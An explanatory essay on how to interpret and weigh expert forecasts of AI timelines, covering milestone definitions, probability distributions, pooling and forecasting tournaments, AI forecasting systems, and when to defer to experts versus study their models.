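# How to judge expert forecasts of AI timelines, and what understanding the arguments adds

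## What an AI timeline forecast says, and where forecasts stand

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, forecasting platforms, companies and independent writers publish these forecasts. Governments, funders and people choosing what to work on use them to decide what is urgent.

The published dates are decades apart. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expected AI to replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027. That spring a standing panel of experts had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 for one milestone and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same. A reader planning around these dates cannot simply average them, because the forecasters were answering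 different questions.

### Which event the date is for

The narrowest of the common milestones is the automated coder, which concerns one job in one kind of company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point when the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than its use of AI for coding. In a later post from the same project, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extend the test to research. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Their broadest milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

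AGI has no agreed definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel uses a stricter definition. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it requires AI to outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee's article is about a forecast that doesn't define AGI at all, the last prediction in the October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The prediction reads only "AGI 2027", and it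 is hard to see how anyone could grade it a year later.

Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation could be fully automated. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median prediction was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. This 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than a real expectation of so long a wait, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close together. Sarma and colleagues instead attribute the gap to deployment, reading full automation as also requiring businesses to adopt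 the machines. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires only that every occupation *could* be automated.

The term "transformative AI" describes a change in the world comparable to the industrial revolution. A forecaster can expect AI to be capable of work long before it has a large effect on jobs. Alexander, for example, separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Readers who take his AGI date as the date of mass job loss would therefore place that loss about a decade earlier than he does.

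People also dispute how quickly one milestone leads to the next. The AI Futures Project treats the step from the superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as short, because automated researchers would build TED-AI. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually reject this link. They expect the step to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, in which case evidence of faster AI research does little to settle when AI will surpass experts in everything else.

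### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates and reports a few points of the spread. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event has happened. The 50th percentile, or median, marks even odds, and the 90th leaves a 10% chance that the event comes later still or never. In August 2026 the three authors of the AI Futures Project's update gave these dates for the automated coder:

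| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In Lifland's row, half of the probability falls in the three and a half years up to January 2030, and the next 40% is spread over the four decades after that. Someone who heard only "2030" would picture a range of a year or two on either side and miss most of what he believed.

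In these rows, the three 10th percentiles lie within five months of each other and the medians within 26 months, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. All three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027. They disagreed mainly about how long it might take if progress ran into trouble. A forecaster who puts 20% on "never" has no 90th percentile at all.

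The median also differs from the most likely year, which comes earlier when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, but in the course of events he considers most likely, it arrives in 2031. Readers have confused the two in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

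The August figures assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow development has reason to expect later dates, but the forecasters have not said how much later.

The August figures went out of date within three months. In early November METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the fastest of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance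 of arriving before 2028. A company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its human coders, so the August medians for the coder also look too late, especially Lifland's.

That was the largest of several changes in one year. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Even a forecaster who gives a wide distribution may revise it within months, so a forecast is of little use without the month it was made.

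It isn't settled whether the November move was right. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with its direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks that people who were surprised by METR should have updated months earlier. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly.

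### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028 runs from 35% to 65%. If TED-AI arrives in time, a forecast of 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, and a forecast of 35% scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225. If it does not, the scores are reversed. One such result is little evidence of skill, because events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. Graders therefore average the score over many questions, which nobody can yet do for AGI. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

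### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasters produce dates in four main ways. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many experts and report the median answer. On a crowd platform such as Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and revise it until the question resolves, and the site combines the entries. A modeller writes down how inputs such as computing power or coding speed lead to an ability, then calculates when the inputs will be sufficient. A scenario writer describes one possible course of events in detail, as in *AI 2027*. Many published forecasts mix these methods. The AI Futures Project, for instance, runs a model and then adjusts its output by judgment.

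Early in 2026, the survey by Grace and colleagues was still the most recent large one that Sarma and colleagues could cite for dates, and its answers are now three years old. Researchers' views were already changing fast at the time of that survey, and their median date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. Sandle (2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this is a view about policy and gives no date.

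LEAP is more current because its organisers question the panel in repeated waves. In spring 2026 they asked about AGI and also about when an AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Members of the public said 2037. The panel puts AGI at 2050, so it expects AI to complete day-long software tasks about 20 years before AGI.

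Dates from AI companies need to be judged separately from other forecasts. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic believes it is on course to automate all of AI research and development, possibly in early 2027, and OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is March 2028. These companies know things that outsiders don't, but their dates are partly plans and come without probabilities. The companies also have an incentive to impress investors and recruits.

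"Self-sustaining AI" is at the far end, and means AI with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing its own population without human labour. Import AI (2026), another newsletter, summarises an interview on the subject with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecaster | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | Lifland and colleagues |
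| Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Nov 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz |
| TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Nov 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Mowshowitz |
| Automated coder | Medians from Nov 2027 to Jan 2030 | Aug 2026 | AI Futures Project | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI research fully automated | As soon as early 2027 | 2026 | Anthropic | *Monday AI Radar 23* |
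| Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | 2026 | OpenAI | *Monday AI Radar 23* |
| AGI (90% of knowledge-work jobs) | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | June 2026 | Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten |
| AGI (LEAP's definition) | Median 2050 | Apr–May 2026 | LEAP panel | Lee |
| AGI (Metaculus's criteria) | About five years away, counting from 2025 | Reported early 2026 | Metaculus users | Sarma and colleagues |
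| Self-sustaining AI | Possible by 2036 | June 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Import AI |
| Self-sustaining AI | Median 50 years away; 10–20% never | June 2026 | Timothy B. Lee | Import AI |
| HLMI | Median 2047 | Oct 2023 | AI researchers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Oct 2023 | AI researchers | Grace and colleagues |

Sorting the forecasts by event and by date removes much of the apparent conflict. Alexander's 2034 and LEAP's 2050, for example, are forecasts for tests of different difficulty. Some of the remaining conflict comes from who is answering. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among participants in an earlier forecasting survey, 17 years before the median for the researchers in the table. Part of the gap arises because the participants' version of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. People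 who choose to spend an evening forecasting AI also probably expect more of it than the average researcher does.

Other disagreements remain after every correction of this kind. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed while discussing the same definition in the same conversation. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagreed about the same milestone in the same month, when both had the same METR findings available. Sarma and colleagues observe that even within a single organisation, people with similar training look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will come.

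## The case for relying on other people's forecasts

If specialists with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates, a newcomer who works through the material will probably add another, less informed date to the range. This is the main reason for deference, which means adopting an estimate because of who made it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. Some people defer to the average or median of many forecasts, and others to a few specialists whose judgment they trust.

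### Why averaging helps

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2034 and 2046, and it arrives in 2032. They are wrong by 4, 2 and 14 years, so their squared errors are 16, 4 and 196, which average 72. The mean of the three dates is 2036, four years late, so its squared error is only 16. The difference of 56 equals the variance of the dates, which is their average squared distance from 2036, or (64 + 4 + 100) / 3.

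The same relation holds for any set of forecasts. If xᵢ stands for each forecast, m for their mean and t for the true value, then

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Scott Page, who studies collective decisions at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. If xᵢ is an individual forecast, m is the mean forecast and t is the true value, then each error, xᵢ − t, is the sum of xᵢ − m and m − t. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t). Differences from the mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel in the average over all forecasters, leaving the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

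Variance is never negative, so a pool can't do worse than its members do on average, though some members can easily beat it. In the example, the pool beats the forecaster who said 2046, ties with the one who said 2028 and loses to the one who said 2034. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) states that the average answer is better, in expectation, than an answer picked at random. Pooling is therefore most useful to someone who cannot tell which forecaster is best.

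The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues that the identity is not an argument for modesty, because a person who sticks to their own opinion is not like a random member of the group. This objection is fair if the person has good reason to think they forecast better than the group's average member, but a newcomer to AI forecasting rarely has such a reason.

Recruiting forecasters just because they disagree would also be a mistake. If a fourth person joins the example and says 2100, the variance rises from 56 to 810, but the average squared error rises from 72 to 1,210, and the pooled date moves to 2052, which is 20 years late. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises advocates of diversity who overlook this. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

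The mean of several dates is a poor summary when someone thinks AGI may never arrive, because "never" isn't a date. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, and the identity also holds for Brier scores. If three people give AGI a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of arriving by some year and it does arrive, they score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. The pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and the difference of 0.06 is again the variance of the three forecasts.

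### What forecasting tournaments found

The identity compares a pool only with its own members, who might all be bad forecasters, so it takes experiments to find out whether pools are accurate. The best-known experiment is a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how competing teams, each using its own method, gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about geopolitical events months to a year ahead. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their answers. According to *Better forecasting*, its lead was so large that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

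The project also tested what makes forecasters accurate. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found support for three methods. They trained people in probability, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before. They put people in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. They also placed the top 2% of performers, called superforecasters, together in elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concluded that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

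These results support pooling, but the winning project did more than average its forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it beat the crowd's simple average through training, teams and the way it combined answers. The project gave extra weight to its top forecasters and then "extremised" the result, moving it further from 50%. It did this because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons might well say 85%. A survey median, like the 2047 for HLMI, involves none of these steps and counts every respondent equally, whether or not they have ever forecast anything.

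EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a newer and much larger analysis, covering about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the pooled probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the probabilities were systematically too high or too low. The overall result offers little reassurance about forecasts of transformative AI, because AI could easily be one of the exceptions and because the tournament questions resolved within about a year.

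### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, a reader has been able to get a pooled forecast of an ordinary event from an AI system instead of a crowd. These systems are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several copies of the model to search and consulted 212 sources. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them is well calibrated on questions like this, but the human's answer was not obviously worth the extra cost.

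The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on the same kinds of questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

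Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price. On market questions, people and AI systems may therefore score similarly partly because both stay close to that price.

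Good Judgment preferred the evidence from Metaculus, where professional forecasters compete against bots each season and had been winning by a large margin. That margin has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals gave it. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, and the summer gap is well within the range of luck (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters are still human, and professionals took the top four places in the summer's combined ranking.

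The summer results also show that adding weak forecasters to a good pool can make it worse, much as the 2100 forecast did in the example above. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best.

De Neufville once argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. He works with a company that makes such bots.

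AI timelines are among the questions where forecasting skill is least proven. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists AI progress as an anomaly because superforecasters, both human and artificial, have underestimated its pace every year. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Policymakers mostly need answers to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as AGI by 2030 if governments restrict the largest training runs.

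### Deferring to specialists

Ajeya Cotra has worked on AI strategy since 2018 and, according to 80,000 Hours, became very influential in AI circles for her work on timelines. Yet she has written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to people like him, meaning engineers at Redwood and METR. She explained that they understand the conceptual arguments she considers most important about as deeply as she does, and have much more hands-on experience with the most capable AI. At the time, she did not regularly use AI systems in her own work.

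Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates what this experience adds ("SWE" stands for software engineering). It distinguishes large projects that an AI can finish through many small improvements from projects that need a clever idea, such as algorithm-heavy software. It also discusses whether tests like METR's underrate AI because the testers did not give it good enough tools. Both points affect how far one can extrapolate from a benchmark score, and both would be hard to infer from the scores alone.

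People who prefer specialists often argue that superforecasters know too little about AI to deserve deference. Superforecasters earned their records mainly on short-term geopolitics, and their success there may not carry over to AI. The selection is also fairly weak. Becoming a superforecaster takes intelligence, open-mindedness and the patience to make about a hundred public forecasts, whereas a mathematician's whole career depends on being right about mathematics. A former Metaculus employee who often questioned professional forecasters about AI recalled that they had almost no awareness of the arguments that it might be transformative, and little interest in them. The superforecasters tended to reason from base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has caused a catastrophe. Their critics reply that the dispute is over which base rate to use. If advanced AI is more like the arrival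 of a more intelligent species than like earlier technologies, the record of those technologies is little help in predicting its effects.

The superforecasters have a good answer to the charge of ignorance. They had access to the same surveys of AI experts as everyone else, and in one tournament they spent nearly three months exchanging arguments with experts, but large disagreements remained. If the experts' arguments were as strong as the experts believed, it is odd that people selected for open-mindedness and accuracy were not persuaded. One superforecaster who took part explains that many of the others suspected another round of hype and he couldn't get them to look closely, so some of them may have seen the arguments without studying them.

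The breadth of the question also favours superforecasters. When AI will transform the world depends on regulation, how quickly businesses adopt it and perhaps conflict between states, as well as technical progress. Nobody has a record of good forecasts across all of these. Dismissing superforecasters for weak arguments is also somewhat circular, because the critic has to judge those arguments by views that the superforecasters reject. And superforecasters don't always give later dates than the experts. In the LEAP panel's spring 2026 answers on day-long software tasks, the superforecasters' median was two years earlier than the experts'.

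Specialist knowledge alone does not guarantee a good forecast. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from experimental evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. The case for specialists still seems strong when the question is narrow and close to their daily work. For example, an engineer who uses AI all day is well placed to say when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. But the same engineer has no obvious advantage in predicting when half of all office jobs will disappear, and a pool of good generalists may well do better.

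### How a novice can choose between experts

Most readers can't judge for themselves, as Cotra could, whether Greenblatt understood the arguments. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what such readers should do when two experts disagree. He considers a novice who has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to test an expert's claims. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

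The list is easier to assess with real forecasters as examples. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Thomas Kwa builds forecasting models at METR, independently of the AI companies. In February 2026 he published a simple model that predicts 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. Geoffrey Hinton is an academic whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

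A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's arguments. Goldman suggests watching how experts debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more, though a smooth debater can give that impression without knowing more. Kwa's forecast does well on this test because it comes from a simple published model, so other people can attack its assumptions one by one. Anthropic's prediction does worse, because Greenblatt had to define "powerful AI" more precisely himself before he could assess the prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Hinton's best-known forecasts come from talks and interviews, where few objections get a full reply. Academic journals can do better. For example, *Foresight* published an essay on AGI by the forecasting scholar Spyros Makridakis,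 followed by six commentaries and then his response.

The *agreement of other experts* is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would have disagreed if it were false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing, however many there are. Agreement with Amodei from inside Anthropic is therefore weak evidence, and OpenAI, which gives a similar date, has similar incentives. Greenblatt, who works for neither company, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%, but he wrote that before METR's findings of November 2026. Kwa's forecast of 2032 is later than the date the AI Futures Project now expects for a superhuman AI researcher, but it also predates those findings. Hinton taught several of the field's leading researchers, so their agreement with him may partly reflect his influence on them.

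Hinton has by far the strongest *credentials*, with a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. But he won them for discoveries about neural networks, and credentials show that someone has mastered a field's accepted methods. No field has accepted methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. Amodei's research experience and Kwa's job at METR show that both understand current AI systems, which is relevant but doesn't show that they can forecast.

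To show how much *interests* can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Amodei has the most money at stake of the three. Kwa and Hinton have less, but that doesn't make them disinterested. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funds, and organisations that study dangers from advanced AI would find it harder to raise money if everyone thought AGI was a century away. Hinton's reputation is tied to his public warnings about AI.

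Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, since even difficult claims become easy to check later. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records one miss for Amodei, on how much code AI would write by 2025, and one for Hinton, on whether AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. One miss each is very little evidence for judging either forecaster, and Kwa's model is too new to have a track record.

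By these tests, Kwa is probably the safest of the three for a novice to rely on, mainly because readers can inspect his reasoning and he has less to gain from a particular answer. His advantage is small, and part of it depends on skills the novice is supposed to lack, such as understanding an objection well enough to tell whether an expert has really answered it.

### What company leaders know and what they gain

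The main argument for listening to Amodei anyway is that he has valuable information the others lack. Company leaders see models before release, know how much computing power they have ordered and can watch how much AI speeds up their own staff. Anthropic's leaders, for example, could have known about the company's speed-up well before METR estimated it in November.

The incentives are large too. Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, together cashed out nearly $2 billion when the company went public in November 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Investors will pay more for a company they expect to automate research next year than for one that might do so in 2045. The early dates may still be sincere, because people who believe in short timelines are more likely to found such a company, and a precise date is embarrassing if it proves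 wrong. Greenblatt, who thought Anthropic's prediction very unlikely, still gave the company some credit for making one.

Private information also helps much more with some claims than with others. A company's leader has an advantage in judging what its next model can do, or how much work AI already does inside the company. That advantage shrinks quickly for claims about the more distant future or the world outside the company, and a leader knows little more than anyone else about how hospitals will use AI in 2035. It therefore makes sense to take leaders' specific claims about the present quite seriously, discount their dates for the next year or two, and give their longer-range dates no special weight.

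Forecasters outside the companies seem to behave roughly this way. Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave Greenblatt comments on his article, so they knew about Anthropic's early-2027 date well before November 2026. They made their largest revision of the year only after METR, which doesn't sell AI models, published its own estimate of Anthropic's progress.

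## The case for working through the arguments

Someone who decides to defer on AI timelines still has to choose whom to follow, and that choice largely determines the date they end up with. A reader who values a record of accuracy will follow superforecasters. One who values inside information will follow company leaders and expect automated research by 2028. One who values academic standing will take the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers, some of whom had probably given the question very little thought. People who favour working through the arguments start from the problem that each choice rests on an opinion about what makes a forecaster good.

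In March 2026, one newcomer to the field said that trying to judge between Kokotajlo and Cotra looked hopeless, because both were surely cleverer, had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information. Half seriously, the newcomer considered assigning a different forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever came up. Taking the mean of the whole group's forecasts does better, in expectation, than picking one forecaster at random, but it still requires deciding who belongs in the group.

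The newcomer eventually gave up this kind of reasoning because it felt rigorous and humble but never led to a view. The alternative is to read the existing forecasts closely enough to know why the forecasters believe them, which is less ambitious than "think for yourself" suggests. People on this side of the debate accept that pure first-principles reasoning about a complicated subject often goes badly wrong. None of them proposes deriving a date from nothing, which would mean ignoring every published forecast, learning machine learning from scratch and building a private model of how computing power grows.

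They also rank the options. Copying a bad source without looking at its reasons is the worst, and copying a good source is somewhat better. Informed deference, which means relying on an expert after studying the expert's reasons and weak points, is better than both. Forming one's own judgement about the underlying questions is the best. The lower rankings are hard to dispute, but putting one's own judgement at the top is doubtful if the ranking is about accuracy, because a newcomer's judgement may well be worse than that of the expert they have just studied. The ranking makes more sense if it is about how much people can do with a view once they hold it.

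People who understand the arguments behind a forecast can update it when new evidence appears. According to *Dangers of deference* (2022), someone who copies an opinion lacks the detail behind it, so they can't work out how new evidence should change it. Someone who has copied the date 2032, for example, doesn't know whether the forecaster already allowed for better coding tools, and can only wait for a new forecast. Copying also weakens the motive to look for evidence, since nothing the person finds will change their view. A commenter on the post replies that deferring saves a lot of effort and probably makes people's beliefs more accurate, provided they defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. For AI timelines, it is hard to say who the mainstream thinkers are.

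### Why there was no consensus to defer to

In September 2021, Holden Karnofsky tried to explain this gap in *AI Timelines*. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had commissioned several long reports on the subject. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These figures didn't contradict any expert consensus, but they also lacked the kind of expert consensus that supports action on climate change.

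Karnofsky argued that no field covers the question of AI timelines. Answering it takes some knowledge of AI, neuroscience, economic history and probability, and no job or degree covers them all. The question may not even suit an academic field, because answering it is more like predicting who will win an election than studying how governments and voters interact, as political scientists do. Karnofsky also didn't want to leave the matter to AI researchers, which he compared to relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change. Both know some of what is relevant, but forecasting is different from building things.

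Karnofsky gave three reasons for not waiting until a consensus forms. AI might arrive before then. Serious criticism comes only when people take a claim seriously, so ignoring the claim delays the discovery of its flaws. And a person who dismisses everything that lacks expert consensus will never be among the first to act on something important. The first and third reasons support acting under uncertainty, but they don't show that an individual gains anything by studying the arguments. The second comes closer to showing this. Karnofsky and his colleagues tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They could get it properly reviewed only after they wrote it out in detail.

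Karnofsky had listed nine sources, so readers could compare his forecast with them. Simon and Vasco did so in 2022 in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Only three of the sources gave probabilities by date. A survey of AI researchers implied about 50% by 2060. Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the cost of training a model as large as the human brain, reached 50% by about 2055. The third source used little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested in it, and gave 13% by 2060.

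Simon and Vasco judged Karnofsky's overall forecast reasonable, but objected that he had defined transformative AI too loosely for anyone to check the prediction and had not stated how much weight each source received. Weighting the three sources equally gives just under 40% by 2060, so Karnofsky must have given the last one little weight or relied on something else. They quote his remark that his best guesses were similar to those in Cotra's report, which suggests that he relied mainly on that report. Six of the nine sources also came from Open Philanthropy. A reader who adopted his date as the summary of a broad literature was therefore mostly adopting one report from his own organisation.

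Several groups have made AI forecasting their main work since 2021, but they haven't reached a consensus. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) observes that most experts still seem not to have thought much about when AGI will arrive. It cites the 2023 survey, in which researchers' answers changed greatly depending on whether they had to give a probability for a stated year or a year for a stated probability. The project gives this as its reason for making its own forecast.

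### What it takes to understand a forecast

The AI Futures Project builds explicit models partly so that other people can see why its members believe what they do. Its members also find that a model helps them see which arguments deserve the most attention. Kokotajlo thinks a detailed model is useful only to someone who has already worked through simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts take it seriously. He doesn't trust the project's model very much, but he trusts no other single method more.

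People can easily read about a model and feel they understand it when they understand very little. Five tests help to distinguish that feeling from real understanding. The example used here is the project's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder, then defined as AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

The reader should first be able to state the structure of the forecast from memory. Here, the forecasters extend the trend in AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) to the length they think an automated coder would need. They then adjust the trend, which could bend downwards if growth in computing power or investment slows, or upwards if AI speeds up its own development or each further doubling of the time horizon becomes easier.

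Next, the reader should be able to *name the input that moves the date most*. A strong candidate in this case is how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. A change in how the project modeled research automation was the main reason its median was three to five years later than in its previous model. New data had less effect.

The third test is to say *what that input is based on*. The forecasters say openly that only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Many AI researchers reported that AI was speeding up their work, but it was unclear by how much, so the date depended heavily on a speedup nobody had measured well.

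Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommends keeping a map of which steps in an argument one takes on faith. This is similar to using the word "sorry" in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, to mark a step that the computer should accept even though nobody has proved it yet. "I accept this speed-up because Lifland does" is a reasonable entry on the map. Someone who keeps such a map can still believe the conclusion, but knows what kind of news should change their mind.

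A reader should then be able to *predict how the forecaster would respond to a given piece of news*. In December 2025, a reader who had passed the first three tests could have predicted that evidence of a large speed-up would move the project's date earlier. This happened in November 2026, when METR published its estimate for Anthropic. The same reader should have expected a smaller change from someone like Tadepalli, who doubts that faster AI research reveals much about AI's progress in other fields. Such predictions are easy to make in hindsight, so a fair test requires the reader to write them down before the forecaster reacts.

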